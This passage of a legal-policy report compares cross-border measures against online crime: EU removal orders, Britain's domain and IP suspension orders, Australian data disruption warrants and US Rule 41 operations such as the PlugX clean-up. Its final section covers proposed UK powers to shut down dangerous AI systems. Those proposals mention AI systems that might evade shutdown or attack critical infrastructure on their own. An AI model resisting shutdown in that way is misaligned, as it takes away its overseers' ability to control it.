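One reason is that the member states had already agreed on what was unlawful. The definition of terrorist content builds on offences in an EU directive, and the consumer law enforces a specified list of EU rules. A Dutch authority that helps Germany is therefore usually enforcing standards that also apply in the Netherlands. Member states would find it much harder to agree on a system for insults to a head of state or false political claims, because their laws on these differ widely.

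The authorities also work under the same Charter, which national courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret. This gives a host state some assurance about orders from other member states. Without a common framework, even close allies can disagree. For example, Australia's abhorrent violent material offence raised free-speech concerns in the United States.

Both laws are also part of the EU's single-market rules. Companies can offer services throughout the EU, so a member state that enforces the rules badly can become a base for harming people elsewhere. In a text adopted during work on the consumer law, the European Parliament (2017) said that weak enforcement let traders escape by relocating within the EU. Because the terrorist content law is a single-market law, it also applies in Denmark, which does not take part in European Production Orders.

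The possibility of later review probably made the one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content easier to accept, because a host that preserves a video can restore it almost exactly as it was. Restarting a server after a shutdown, however, does not undo interrupted transactions or bring back lost data. States could therefore support rapid removal of public posts while objecting to equally rapid shutdowns of whole systems.

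### The free-expression dispute

Critics worry most that lawful material will be removed by mistake. In *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, a chapter on the terrorist content law, Albus warns that short deadlines, high fines and orders without judicial review in some countries could lead to excessive removal. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, points out that companies can contest an order's assessment of the material only after complying, so a company that recognises the material as a news report must still take it down first.

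Supporters can point out that the law expressly protects journalism, research and controversial opinions, and requires countries to ensure that penalties do not encourage companies to remove lawful material. But these protections depend on the authority applying them correctly, because a company cannot use them to delay an order. A police officer who mistakes a documentary for propaganda can have it removed across the EU within an hour.

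For that reason, some critics want judges to approve orders beforehand. They argue that police may lack the legal expertise to weigh free expression, and object to one country's police deciding what people in every other member state can see. Requiring a judge's approval would make orders take longer to issue, but companies could still have one hour to comply. The requirement could also include an exception for emergencies, as the rules on production orders do for some types of data.

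The host state's power to review foreign orders is a real check on them, and FRA considers it an important set of safeguards. But the review can block an order only for a serious or manifest breach, so a doubtful one can survive. FRA also argues that people should have an effective remedy where their rights were violated, without having to turn to another member state. Somebody in France whose video is removed from a Dutch site because of a German order would have to seek a remedy abroad, either by asking the Dutch authority for a review or by suing in Germany.

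The consumer law has drawn similar criticism. The Open Rights Group's *Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation*, a page by a British digital rights organisation, describes the powers in an earlier draft as "website censorship and domain seizures". The last-resort conditions partly address this concern, and authorities must act proportionately and respect the Charter. But deleting a domain name can still take down lawful pages along with unlawful ones.

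For WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, the consultancy Ecorys studied how the terrorist content law has worked in the Netherlands. The resulting *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026) found no evidence of systematic rights violations or excessive removal, but it also found the law's wider impact hard to measure. The findings may not hold across the EU, especially as member states give the power to order removals to different kinds of authority.

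When a company removes a post after a referral, it decides under its own rules, so the 72-hour review of removal orders does not apply. Referrals are also far more common than orders (190,000 compared with 3,400), so any excessive removal may be easier to miss among them. The European Commission (2026) said in February that it would consider revising the law after its evaluation.

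## Britain's orders to suspend IP addresses and domain names abroad

Under Schedule 18 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a British judge can order a company anywhere in the world to make an IP address or domain name unreachable for up to 12 months. No treaty obliges another country to enforce the order. EU removal orders differ because the host state has agreed to punish companies that ignore them.

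The previous government proposed a similar power. In Hansard's *Criminal Justice Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2024), the minister Chris Philp told a committee of MPs that criminals were using domain names and IP addresses to commit fraud and spread malware. That bill lapsed at the 2024 general election, and the new government put the power in its own bill.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but section 255 left the government to set the start date for Schedule 18 by regulations. Nominet, the company that runs the .uk registry, reported in *UK Crime and Policing Act* that the Home Office expected these regulations by the end of November. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Domain and IP Suspension Powers Take Effect* that the orders became available to officers of the Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, on 30 November. The Act allows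 different start dates for different purposes, but the police probably got the power on the same day, since the Home Office's timetable was for the powers as a whole. The power is too new to have a track record.

### Voluntary suspension

British police already get many domain names suspended without going to court. They report the name to the registry, registrar or address holder, which suspends it for breaking the terms of service. Nominet suspends .uk names this way under its Criminal Practices Policy. It recently added the Gambling Commission to the agencies that can use the policy and plans to add HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority.

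The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), describes these arrangements as the "first port of call" even with the new power. It predicts that the police will rarely need an order against a British company. The orders are mainly for companies abroad, because most registries and registrars are outside Britain and, according to the government, will not act without a court order.

A foreign company that insists on a court order may want one from a court in its own country. Some foreign registries will accept a British judge's order as sufficient evidence of a crime, and the new power fills a gap for them, but it is much less useful with a registry that wants a local order.

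Voluntary suspension is fast and cheap, but no judge checks it. A customer who loses a domain name this way has to dispute the decision with the company, much like someone whose post is removed after an EU referral. Schedule 18 preserves this arrangement, because a judge can normally make an order only if the company would not otherwise act.

### From a British police force to a foreign registry

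Suppose state A in the fraud example is Britain, and the registry for the fake bank's domain is in state C. The case could go as follows:

1. The police ask the registry or the registrar to suspend the name. They can probably skip this step if the company's published policy is to act only on court orders.
2. A police superintendent, or someone more senior, makes or authorises an application for an order.
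3. The police send the application to a Crown Court judge with a draft order. They can ask the judge to decide without telling the registry or the fraudster.
4. The judge decides whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case meets four conditions.
5. The police serve the order on the registry, for instance by email.
6. The registry suspends the name or refuses.

Officers of the National Crime Agency, HM Revenue and Customs and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can also apply. The Gambling Commission can apply only in England and Wales. In Scotland, applications must come from a procurator fiscal (a public prosecutor) and go to a sheriff (a judge).

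For England and Wales, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* set out the court procedure. The police must normally notify the company and anyone else the order would affect, giving them at least two business days to respond. Since the fraudster is one of those people, the police will often want to use the exception for cases where waiting would defeat the purpose of the application. The judge can then decide in private, without a hearing and in the other side's absence. To make up for this, the applicant must declare that the application is true and contains everything material to the decision, which should include facts that count against an order.

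Neither the Schedule nor the rules set a deadline for the judge to decide or for the company to comply. The judge can shorten time limits and accept an oral application, so the police might get an order the same day. The order can set a deadline for the company, and the police have good reason to put one in their draft.

### The four conditions

The conditions for a domain name order are:

1. Someone is using the name for serious crime, or will use it.
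2. The case has a link to Britain. It is enough that a "UK person" is behind the crime or is a victim of it, that the crime is connected with unlicensed gambling, or that the name is hosted on a device in Britain.
3. Preventing access is necessary and proportionate to stop the name being used for serious crime.
4. Nobody will prevent access without an order, or preventing access in some other way would seriously harm the effort against the crime.

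The fake-bank fraud meets the second condition if the program has robbed one person who lives in Britain. The definition of a UK person also covers British citizens living abroad and companies incorporated in Britain. Because one victim is enough, a judge could suspend a name worldwide over a fraud that mostly harms people elsewhere. Keeping such orders reasonable therefore depends mainly on the third condition.

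The last part of the fourth condition helps when a request might backfire. If a registrar usually warns its customers before suspending them, a fraudster could use the warning to move the stolen money or wipe the server. Unlike an ordinary request, an order can legally require the registrar to keep it confidential.

The conditions for suspending an IP address are almost the same, except that the address must already be in use for crime. Police who expect a fraudster to use a newly registered domain name resembling a bank's can try to suspend it before anyone clicks on it, but they can't do the same with an IP address. This difference makes sense because a misspelling of a bank's name can reveal its purpose in advance, while an unused IP address is just a number that could be assigned to any customer.

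An IP address order goes to a company that allocates addresses from a supply it received for that purpose. Many hosting companies do this, so the British police could send an order to the hosting company in state B as well as to the registry in state C.

### What counts as serious crime

The Schedule has two tests for serious crime, and a case has to pass only one. The first is that an adult with no previous convictions could reasonably expect at least three years in prison for the offence. This is stricter than the three-year threshold in the CLOUD Act agreements and the EU's production orders, which applies to the maximum sentence. Many offences have a maximum of five or ten years, but first offenders usually get much less.

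The second test is far broader. It covers any crime that involves violence, "results in substantial financial gain" or is committed by many people with a common purpose. A fraud that takes small sums from thousands of people would meet the test because the total gain is substantial. A minor offence at a large protest, such as blocking a road, might also meet it, and the police could then apply to suspend the website used to organise the protest. A judge should refuse if the site mostly contains lawful political speech, because suspending it would be disproportionate. But the definition of serious crime would not prevent the application, and the organisers might not be in court to oppose it.

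The conduct can be legal where the company is, as long as it would be a crime if it all happened in Britain. This matters most for gambling sites, which may have a licence in another country and break the law only by accepting British customers. The Gambling Commission collects evidence through test purchases, in which its staff open the site from a British IP address, deposit money and gamble it.

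As the Schedule is worded, unlicensed gambling is a serious crime only if it passes one of the two general tests. Nominet's explanation suggests that it qualifies automatically, but the gambling provision replaces only the need for a British victim. A profitable casino would probably pass because of its financial gain, while a small site might not.

Suspending a casino's domain would also cut off customers in countries where the casino is legal. The casino could instead block only visitors from Britain, and if it had offered to do so, a judge might reasonably ask why the Commission needed a worldwide suspension.

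### Length, secrecy and challenge

A suspension lasts up to 12 months, and the police can ask for any number of extensions of up to 12 months each. To grant one, the judge only has to find reasonable grounds to believe that continuing the suspension is necessary and proportionate. A name could therefore stay suspended for years without anyone being charged.

A company that receives notice of an application must keep it secret. If the judge makes the order, that duty ends unless the order includes its own secrecy requirement, which must specify when it expires. Nominet points out that such a duty would stop a registry and a registrar from telling each other about the order. A registrar might then spend hours looking for a technical fault when a customer complains that a site has stopped working.

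Anyone affected by a suspension can ask a judge to change or cancel it. That includes the domain's owner and probably businesses that depend on the domain. The government's factsheet describes a narrower right, mentioning only challenges by the company that received the order. There is no time limit, but the rules require people to apply as soon as practicable once they know they have grounds.

The right is hard to use from abroad. A shop owner in Brazil whose site shares an IP address with a fraudulent one would first have to learn that a British court had ordered the suspension, and might then need a British lawyer. The police must normally serve the order on affected people, but the court can waive this requirement. The Schedule doesn't provide for compensation or an automatic review by a second judge.

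IP address orders pose a greater risk to bystanders than domain name orders because many unrelated sites can share one address. In 2022, after a copyright ruling, Austrian internet providers blocked 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites. People in Austria lost access to thousands of sites unrelated to the case. Under Schedule 18, a judge ought to refuse an order like that as disproportionate, provided the police know what else is using the address and tell the court.

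### Service without enforcement

The police can serve an order on a foreign company by email, by delivering it to the company's British office, or by using an address in Britain that the company has given for the purpose. If neither these nor any other methods are reasonably practicable, they can leave the order somewhere in Britain for the company to inspect and take suitable steps to tell the company about it. British law then treats the company as having received the order, even if nobody there has read it.

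Making the company obey is much harder. In England and Wales, the order has the effect of a Crown Court order, and a company that disobeys it commits contempt of court. The court could fine a British registrar and collect the money, but it could do little to a registry with no staff, money or customers in Britain, because a state's power to enforce its laws largely stops at its border.

British overseas production orders have the same weakness. A company that obeyed a suspension order would not break the American ban on disclosing data, but it may face other risks, such as a customer suing for breach of contract and arguing that a British order is no excuse. Schedule 18 does not protect the company from such a lawsuit, and even if it did, a British statute could not settle the question in a foreign court.

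The government's factsheet gives two answers on how Britain will get results overseas. First, ICANN has published guidance on recognising foreign court orders. This may help the police write an order that a registry can understand and verify, but it does not compel anyone to comply. Second, Britain would consider police cooperation and mutual legal assistance if a company "did not respond favourably". Britain would then return to the slow process described earlier, asking the host state to use its own powers. Neither cybercrime convention clearly requires a country to suspend a domain name.

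The host state may have its own power to disable the IP address or domain name. American prosecutors, for example, have often seized .com names under American forfeiture law, which they can do because the .com registry is in Virginia. In such a case, the British order would mainly serve as evidence that a judge had looked at the facts.

### Google and Equustek

A Canadian case shows what can happen when a large company resists. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling products based on Equustek's trade secrets. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink kept moving its content to new pages. A Canadian court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and the Supreme Court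 of Canada upheld that order in June 2017 by seven votes to two.

Google asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The court agreed and issued a preliminary injunction that November and a permanent one in December. It relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The court did not decide whether the order also violated the First Amendment. The ruling doesn't bind other American courts, and the judge heard only Google's side because Equustek did not defend the case.

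Google then asked the Canadian court to lift its order and lost. In 2018, a judge in British Columbia explained that the American ruling only prevented anyone from using an American court to make Google remove the websites. Google was still free to remove them. The order still applied in Canada, where Google had business to lose.

Whether an American registrar complies with a British suspension order would probably depend on how much business it does in Britain. A registrar with a British subsidiary and thousands of British customers has a strong reason to comply, whatever an American court might rule, while one with no business in Britain could ignore the order without going to court. Few companies would pay lawyers to keep a fake bank's website online, but a registrar that did want an American ruling could try Google's argument about section 230.

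### 4chan and Kiwi Farms against Ofcom

The companies behind two American websites, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, are suing Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, in a federal court in Washington. 4chan is an anonymous message board, and Kiwi Farms is a forum notorious for harassment campaigns. The companies filed the suit in August 2025, after Ofcom demanded information from them and threatened penalties. Neither has offices or assets in Britain. They argue that Ofcom's demands violate the US Constitution and that Ofcom has to use official treaty channels to bind an American company and cannot do so by email.

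Ofcom responds that it is immune from being sued in American courts because it is a public body of a foreign state. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer, and 4chan's lawyers said the company would not pay.

If Ofcom wins on immunity, the court may never decide whether Ofcom's demands are valid. Even then, Ofcom would still need an American court's help to collect the fine. If the websites win their argument about email, American registrars could use the ruling to challenge suspension orders sent by email.

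The comparison is limited because Ofcom is regulating the websites themselves, which see the case as a fight over their own users' speech. A suspension order goes to a company further from the dispute, and a judge has to approve it first. The police should therefore get better cooperation on a phishing domain than Ofcom has had from 4chan, but they would probably meet more resistance if they tried to suspend the domain of a controversial forum.

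Ofcom can also ask a British court to order British internet providers to block a site, which requires no help from abroad. Schedule 18 might allow something similar, since it does not expressly require the company that blocks an address to be the one that allocated it. On a literal reading, a judge could order a British internet provider to block its customers' access to a server in B. However, Philp described the power as aimed at the organisation responsible for providing the address, and a court may well read it that way.

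### What a suspended name leaves running

If the registry in C obeys, the link to the fake bank stops working. As with any domain hold, though, the program keeps running in B and can still use the passwords it has collected. It can also start sending links to a new domain, which the fraudster can buy for a few pounds.

The original order covers only the names specified in it, so the police would need another order for the new name. They could probably list several names in one application if they knew or could predict them. Repeat work seems to be normal, since the Gambling Commission regularly rechecks sites it has disrupted and starts a second round of disruption if they have become available in Britain again.

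A suspension order under Schedule 18 only makes a company "prevent access" to a domain name. It doesn't let the police take over the name, as an EU consumer authority sometimes can, or redirect it to their own server to see whose computers are trying to connect. When the order expires, a fraudster who was using the name may get it back if the registration is still active.

An IP address order to the hosting company would disrupt the fraud more. If the company stopped all traffic to and from the address, the program could not reach its victims or their banks. But a company could argue that preventing access to an address only means blocking incoming connections. The program could then keep making outgoing connections, including those it uses to empty accounts. The police should therefore state in their draft order that it covers traffic in both directions.

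Even then, the order would apply to the server's address, not the server itself. The hosting company would not have to switch off the program, delete it or close the customer's account. If the company's systems automatically assign a new address when the customer asks for one, the program could be back online within minutes. A cooperative company would prevent this by closing the account under its own terms, but a company could comply fully with the British order and still keep the customer.

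## Police warrants to disrupt computers remotely

A British suspension order works only if a company carries it out. Police can act without the hosting company's help by connecting to the server over the internet and disabling the program themselves, but if the server is abroad, they are using police powers inside another country.

### Australia's data disruption warrant

In August 2021, Australia's Parliament created the data disruption warrant, which lets the Australian Federal Police (AFP) add, copy, delete or alter data on a computer to frustrate a crime. The *Surveillance Devices Act 2004* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) contains the rules and defines data to include programs, so the AFP could delete the fake-bank program.

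To apply for a warrant, an officer must reasonably suspect that a certain kind of offence has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and that it involves data on the target computer. The officer must also suspect that disrupting the data is likely to "substantially assist" in frustrating offences of that kind. Most qualifying offences have a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police don't need to be planning a prosecution, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Surveillance Devices Act 2004 Annual Report 2024–25* describes the warrants as meant for cases where prosecution is not feasible.

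A senior officer has to endorse the application, which goes to a judge or a member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, a body that reviews government decisions. The judge or tribunal member must find the disruption reasonably necessary and proportionate, after considering how likely it is to work, whether there is another way to stop the crime, and how it would affect people using the computer lawfully. A warrant lasts up to 90 days, and the AFP can ask for extensions. In urgent cases, officers can apply by phone and send their sworn statement up to 72 hours later.

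The warrant can also allow officers to enter buildings, take a computer away temporarily, intercept communications, and reach the target through somebody else's computer. They may hide what they have done, but they must not cause anyone a permanent loss of money, digital currency or other property apart from data. For example, they could delete the fraudulent program, but not if that would permanently destroy cryptocurrency stored on the same server.

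Police can also get an order forcing someone who knows the system, such as a network administrator, to help them. According to George Criminal Lawyers' *Federal government granted unprecedented access to your online accounts* (2021), refusing can lead to up to 10 years in prison. An administrator who never leaves state B is unlikely to face that penalty.

### Consent from a foreign official

If Australian police know that the server they want to disrupt is in the United States, the judge or tribunal member cannot authorise the disruption unless an appropriate American official has agreed to it. If the police learn the server's location only after they get the warrant, they need the same agreement before using the warrant there.

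Australia's treaty-backed production orders do not need US approval in each case because the United States consented to them in advance, but it gave no advance consent for disruption.

| | International production order | Data disruption warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts on the data | The American company | Australian police |
| What happens to the program | It keeps running | Police can alter or delete it |
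| American consent | Given in advance, through the agreement | Needed in each case, if police know the server is in the United States |
| Effect of a refusal | Australia can try to penalise the company under its own law | Police may not touch the server |

Australian police could therefore use the agreement to get a copy of the server's contents, but they would still need an American official's consent before deleting the program they found there. With that consent, they could delete it without the hosting company's cooperation.

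Police don't need foreign consent if everyone carrying out the warrant is physically in Australia and the location of the data "is unknown or cannot reasonably be determined". A fraudster who hides a server's location may therefore make the server easier for Australia to disrupt. On the Act's wording, the exception seems to end once the police learn where the server is.

If police act in a known foreign country without the required consent, Australian courts cannot admit the resulting evidence in a trial for the offence. Police use their power to disrupt computers mainly when they don't expect a trial, so this rule is a weak deterrent.

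### Seven warrants in four years

The AFP obtained two data disruption warrants in 2021–22, none in 2022–23 and one in 2023–24, according to the Parliament of Australia (2026). It obtained four in 2024–25, one of them on a second attempt after a tribunal member had asked for more information. The Department of Home Affairs says the offences behind those four warrants included misuse of personal financial information, dealing in the proceeds of crime, and hacking for fraud and espionage. The department's figures do not show how many of the computers were abroad.

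In the same year, Australian agencies obtained 42 computer access warrants, which let them look at data on a computer to gather evidence. These warrants were about ten times as common as disruption warrants, even under purely national law. The consent rule can explain only part of that gap, because both kinds of warrant require foreign consent when the computer is in a known foreign country.

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor reviewed the warrants using classified reports, private hearings and public evidence. According to the Parliament of Australia's summary, he concluded that they were effective and that police had used them where other warrants would probably have failed. The Law Council of Australia, relying on public evidence in its *Review of Surveillance Legislation Amendment (Identify and Disrupt) Act 2021 (Cth)*, was not persuaded that data disruption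 warrants were necessary. The Monitor had better information, but seven warrants are very few to judge by, and outsiders cannot check what he saw.

The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) was much more critical of how police got the warrants. Tribunal members, rather than judges, had issued every warrant he examined, which he called "inappropriate and unsustainable". He wanted retired judges to issue them, with independent technical advice and a public interest monitor involved.

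The government put off deciding on those changes. The power was due to expire on 4 September 2026, but Parliament extended it by three years in an Act that received Royal Assent on 26 August, George Criminal Lawyers reports in an October update. The government accepted the Monitor's advice to take the power away from the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, the only other agency that had it. The Commission had not sought any data disruption warrants in the period the Monitor reviewed.

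### American warrants under Rule 41

The FBI disrupts computers remotely using search warrants issued under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. The rule used to confine most warrants to the judge's own federal court district. The Justice Department (2013) asked for a change because investigators of internet crime often did not know which district a computer was in. It later pointed out that some courts had thrown out evidence from remote searches solely because of the district limit.

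The amendment took effect on 1 December 2016, according to Coppage, in *The New Rule 41*. It lets a judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred issue a warrant for remote access to computers elsewhere, in two situations:

- Somebody has used technology to conceal where the computer or the data is.
- The case concerns computers that hackers have damaged, for instance by infecting them with malicious software, and the computers are in five or more districts.

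The rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, covers data "within or outside that district". Since every district is American, the natural reading is that the amendment determines which American judge can issue a warrant and does not extend the judge's power to other countries. American courts also generally presume that a law does not apply abroad unless it clearly indicates otherwise.

As in Australia, this limit is hard to apply when a server's location is concealed, because if the FBI doesn't know whether the server is in Ohio or in state B, the judge doesn't know either. A warrant might protect the agents under American law, but it could not give them B's consent. If the FBI already knew that the fake-bank server was in B, neither part of the amendment would apply, because the location would no longer be hidden and the fraud tricks its victims without damaging their computers.

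### The PlugX clean-up

In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Mustang Panda, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had used this version of PlugX to control computers and steal information. Many of the infected machines were home computers, and their owners typically did not know about the infection.

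French police and Sekoia.io, a French security company, led the international operation against PlugX. Sekoia.io had found that the program could receive a command to delete itself. French authorities said they had control of the program's infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. French police could probably have sent the command to infected computers in many countries, including the United States.

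The FBI instead got its own warrants for the American computers. It first tested the command and concluded that running it would not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of people's files. A federal court in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department did not name the rule behind the warrants in its announcement, but the use of a single court for infected computers across the country fits the second part of the 2016 amendment. Rule 41 refers to searching, seizing and copying, while the Australian law expressly allows deletion, so the American warrants had a less explicit legal basis for deletion.

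The French authorities acted separately, through the cyber division of the Paris prosecutor's office and a cybercrime unit of the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces. They had no powers under the American warrants, nor did the FBI have any under French law. *FBI deletes PlugX malware from over 4,200 computers*, an anonymous article, reports that several countries received the remedy through Europol and that the clean-up began on 18 July 2024. It lists France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria among the countries where PlugX had been removed.

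In the fraud example, A could similarly work out how to disable the program and give the method to B, whose police would use it under B's own law. That would be much faster than B investigating from scratch. But B would need a domestic power to delete the program, which most parties to the Budapest Convention do not clearly have. B might also hesitate more than the countries in the PlugX case did, because they were helping the owners of infected computers, whereas the fake-bank server is controlled by a suspect who may object in court.

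### Whether acting without consent violates sovereignty

The argument against unilateral action rests mostly on the limits on enforcement jurisdiction. If country B's police need legal authority to delete a program from a server in B, then country A's police are exercising the same kind of power when they delete it remotely from A. It makes little difference to B that nobody crossed the border. A's officers may also be breaking B's hacking laws, and they could ruin an investigation that B's police have already started.

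The other problem is reciprocity. If Australia could delete a fraudulent program in another country without asking, a repressive government could claim the same right against a critic's website hosted in Australia, because each government would decide for itself what counted as a crime.

Those who favour unilateral action reply that territory is a poor basis for limiting police powers when police cannot tell where a computer is. If police had to identify the host state before acting, criminals could protect themselves by hiding the computer's location. Even when police know the location, the host state may take months to respond or may be sheltering the criminals, while people in A keep losing money. Deleting one fraudulent program also interferes far less with B than sending officers to raid a data centre there.

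Governments disagree about whether international law has a specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. In 2018, Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said that it had none beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that a cyberattack on French systems by another state could breach French sovereignty. Both statements were mainly about states' operations against each other. Even if Britain is right, the older rule against enforcing one's law in another country could still apply to police.

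The objection to disrupting a server abroad without the host state's consent is stronger when police know where the server is, because they can ask. Australian law requires consent in that case. The PlugX operation is consistent with the same principle, although the countries involved may have wanted to avoid diplomatic complaints or liability rather than to follow a legal rule. When the location is truly unknown, police have nobody to ask, so Australia's exception for such cases is easier to defend. The exception would be more convincing if the Act also required police to tell the host state once they identified it.

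### American operations against criminal groups abroad

The United States may be moving further from a consent rule. In August 2026, President Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), a memorandum ordering officials to set up a program for operations against foreign criminal groups. These operations can include disrupting or destroying computer systems, and vetted American companies can take part under federal supervision.

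Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review each proposed operation and approve it in writing. They cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum requires compliance with America's international obligations but does not expressly require the host state's consent. How much this protects B depends on how the United States interprets those obligations, whose content is disputed.

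The program covers any foreign group that commits online crime against Americans, so it could reach a gang behind the fake-bank fraud, though probably not a fraudster working alone. Officials are to assume a group does not belong to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows it does. Michael Garcia, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, worries about accidentally hitting a foreign government and about the lack of court oversight, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet* (2026). The memorandum provides for any necessary court approval when an operation is aimed at an American, but most targets will be foreigners abroad.

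ComplexDiscovery also notes that an American official's approval does not make an operation lawful in the country where the computer is, and that company staff who took part could be prosecuted there. The operating procedures were due around 11 October. The article appeared before that deadline, and the government had not announced any operations by then.

### Damage to bystanders

Acting remotely can let police avoid disrupting other customers on a shared server, but they may misjudge what else depends on the virtual machine they target. The machine might also run a small company's booking system, or belong to an innocent business whose password a fraudster stole.

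Australian law lets police interfere with other people's lawful use of a computer if that is necessary to carry out the warrant, and cause them loss or damage if that is reasonably necessary and proportionate. When police learn that they have caused material loss to a lawful user, the AFP has seven days to notify the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects its records. The law does not limit this duty to losses suffered by users in Australia, but a business in B may not know that Australian police caused its system to fail, especially because the warrant lets them conceal what they did.

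The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, warned before the 2016 amendment that a single US warrant could cover millions of computers, including those of crime victims. A mistake in a deletion command could damage many of them at once. The FBI reduced that risk in the PlugX case through testing, but it was deleting a known program with that program's own command. Police would find it harder to test a command against an unfamiliar program on a rented server, and they would have less time to test if they were rushing to stop a fraud.

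Rule 41 requires agents to make a reasonable effort to give notice of a remote search (US Courts, 2015 draft). In the PlugX case, the FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the computers' owners. Notified owners can at least check their computers for damage and complain, but the notice may come only after the malware has been deleted.

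## Shutdown and inspection powers for AI systems in Britain and the EU

Police disruption warrants are for stopping crimes, but in 2026 some British politicians proposed letting a minister shut down an AI system, or the whole data centre running it, if the system became dangerous. They tried to add this power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting the computer systems behind essential services such as energy, water and healthcare. The government refused and later proposed powers to inspect AI developers. The European Union can already take an AI model off its market, and since August 2026 it can fine developers who don't comply.

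### New clause 12

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward the first version. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as sponsors, including two Conservatives.

New clause 12 would not have created a shutdown power directly. It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems they use or deploy. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

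1. something had compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the Bill protects
2. an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused this or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting on its own
3. the result was likely enough to be catastrophic, meaning large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

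Much of the clause dealt with preparation, requiring data centre operators to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, give the minister a secure way to contact them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another one before restarting. Neglecting these duties would have been an offence, and regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves in response.

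The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If officials intervened after a suspected offence, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel their requirements or award compensation. The clause set no deadline for obeying a shutdown order and did not expressly make refusal an offence, so its force would have depended on the regulations.

MPs considered the clause on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Bill then went to the House of Lords without it.

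### The Lords proposals

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea over the summer. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that he called it a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure. American lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act after incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

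His text, published in UK Parliament's August list of amendments, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, kept Sobel's emergency test almost unchanged. It differed mainly in requiring AI providers, as well as data centre operators, to prepare for a shutdown. This would be useful because a data centre operator may not know which of its customers' machines are running a particular AI system, but the AI provider probably does. Neglecting these duties could lead to two years in prison.

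The clause would cover AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", meaning those available to many people in Britain or to organisations running essential services. An agent that a developer was still testing internally might not qualify. But the minister could shut down the data centre it ran in, because that part of the clause applies to any AI system operating from a data centre.

A popular system could qualify even if its servers were abroad. But if a foreign provider refused to shut it down, the minister would have the same enforcement problem as a British judge who orders a foreign registry to suspend a domain name.

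Lord Clement-Jones also proposed stronger powers for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Institute could set safety standards for some of the most capable AI systems, inspect those systems, and make a provider or operator suspend one that didn't meet the standards. It could act on a "material risk" to the systems behind essential services without waiting for an emergency.

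Baroness Kidron wanted the Institute to approve certain AI products before companies could offer them in Britain. The companies would have to show that their products could not, for example, evade shutdown or attack critical infrastructure on their own.

### The government's refusal

On 11 September, the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere or somebody developed it abroad, according to Slashdot's summary of a BBC report (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

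If an AI system on American servers is attacking British hospitals, cutting off its British users won't stop the attack, which is a good argument against relying on a ban on access.

The argument is weaker against Sobel and Lord Clement-Jones's proposal, because it also included a power to shut down the machines an attack was coming from. If those machines were in a British data centre, turning them off would stop that attack, even if someone could later start another copy abroad. Similarly, the government considered domain suspension orders worth having even though a fraudster can buy a new domain name after a British court suspends the old one.

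The possible damage from a shutdown is a better reason for caution. A large data centre may also serve hospitals and banks, so closing it could disrupt the services the minister is trying to protect. Shutting down only the AI system would avoid much of this harm, but the minister would have to know which machines the system was running on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, understood the government's decision. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine *Monitor*, reports his view that one country's off switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and infrastructure companies cooperated. The Lords clause would have required some cooperation, at least from companies with a presence in Britain. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed power but told ITPro that it solved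 only half the problem because Britain depends too heavily on foreign technology companies.

A week before the refusal, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

### National security directions

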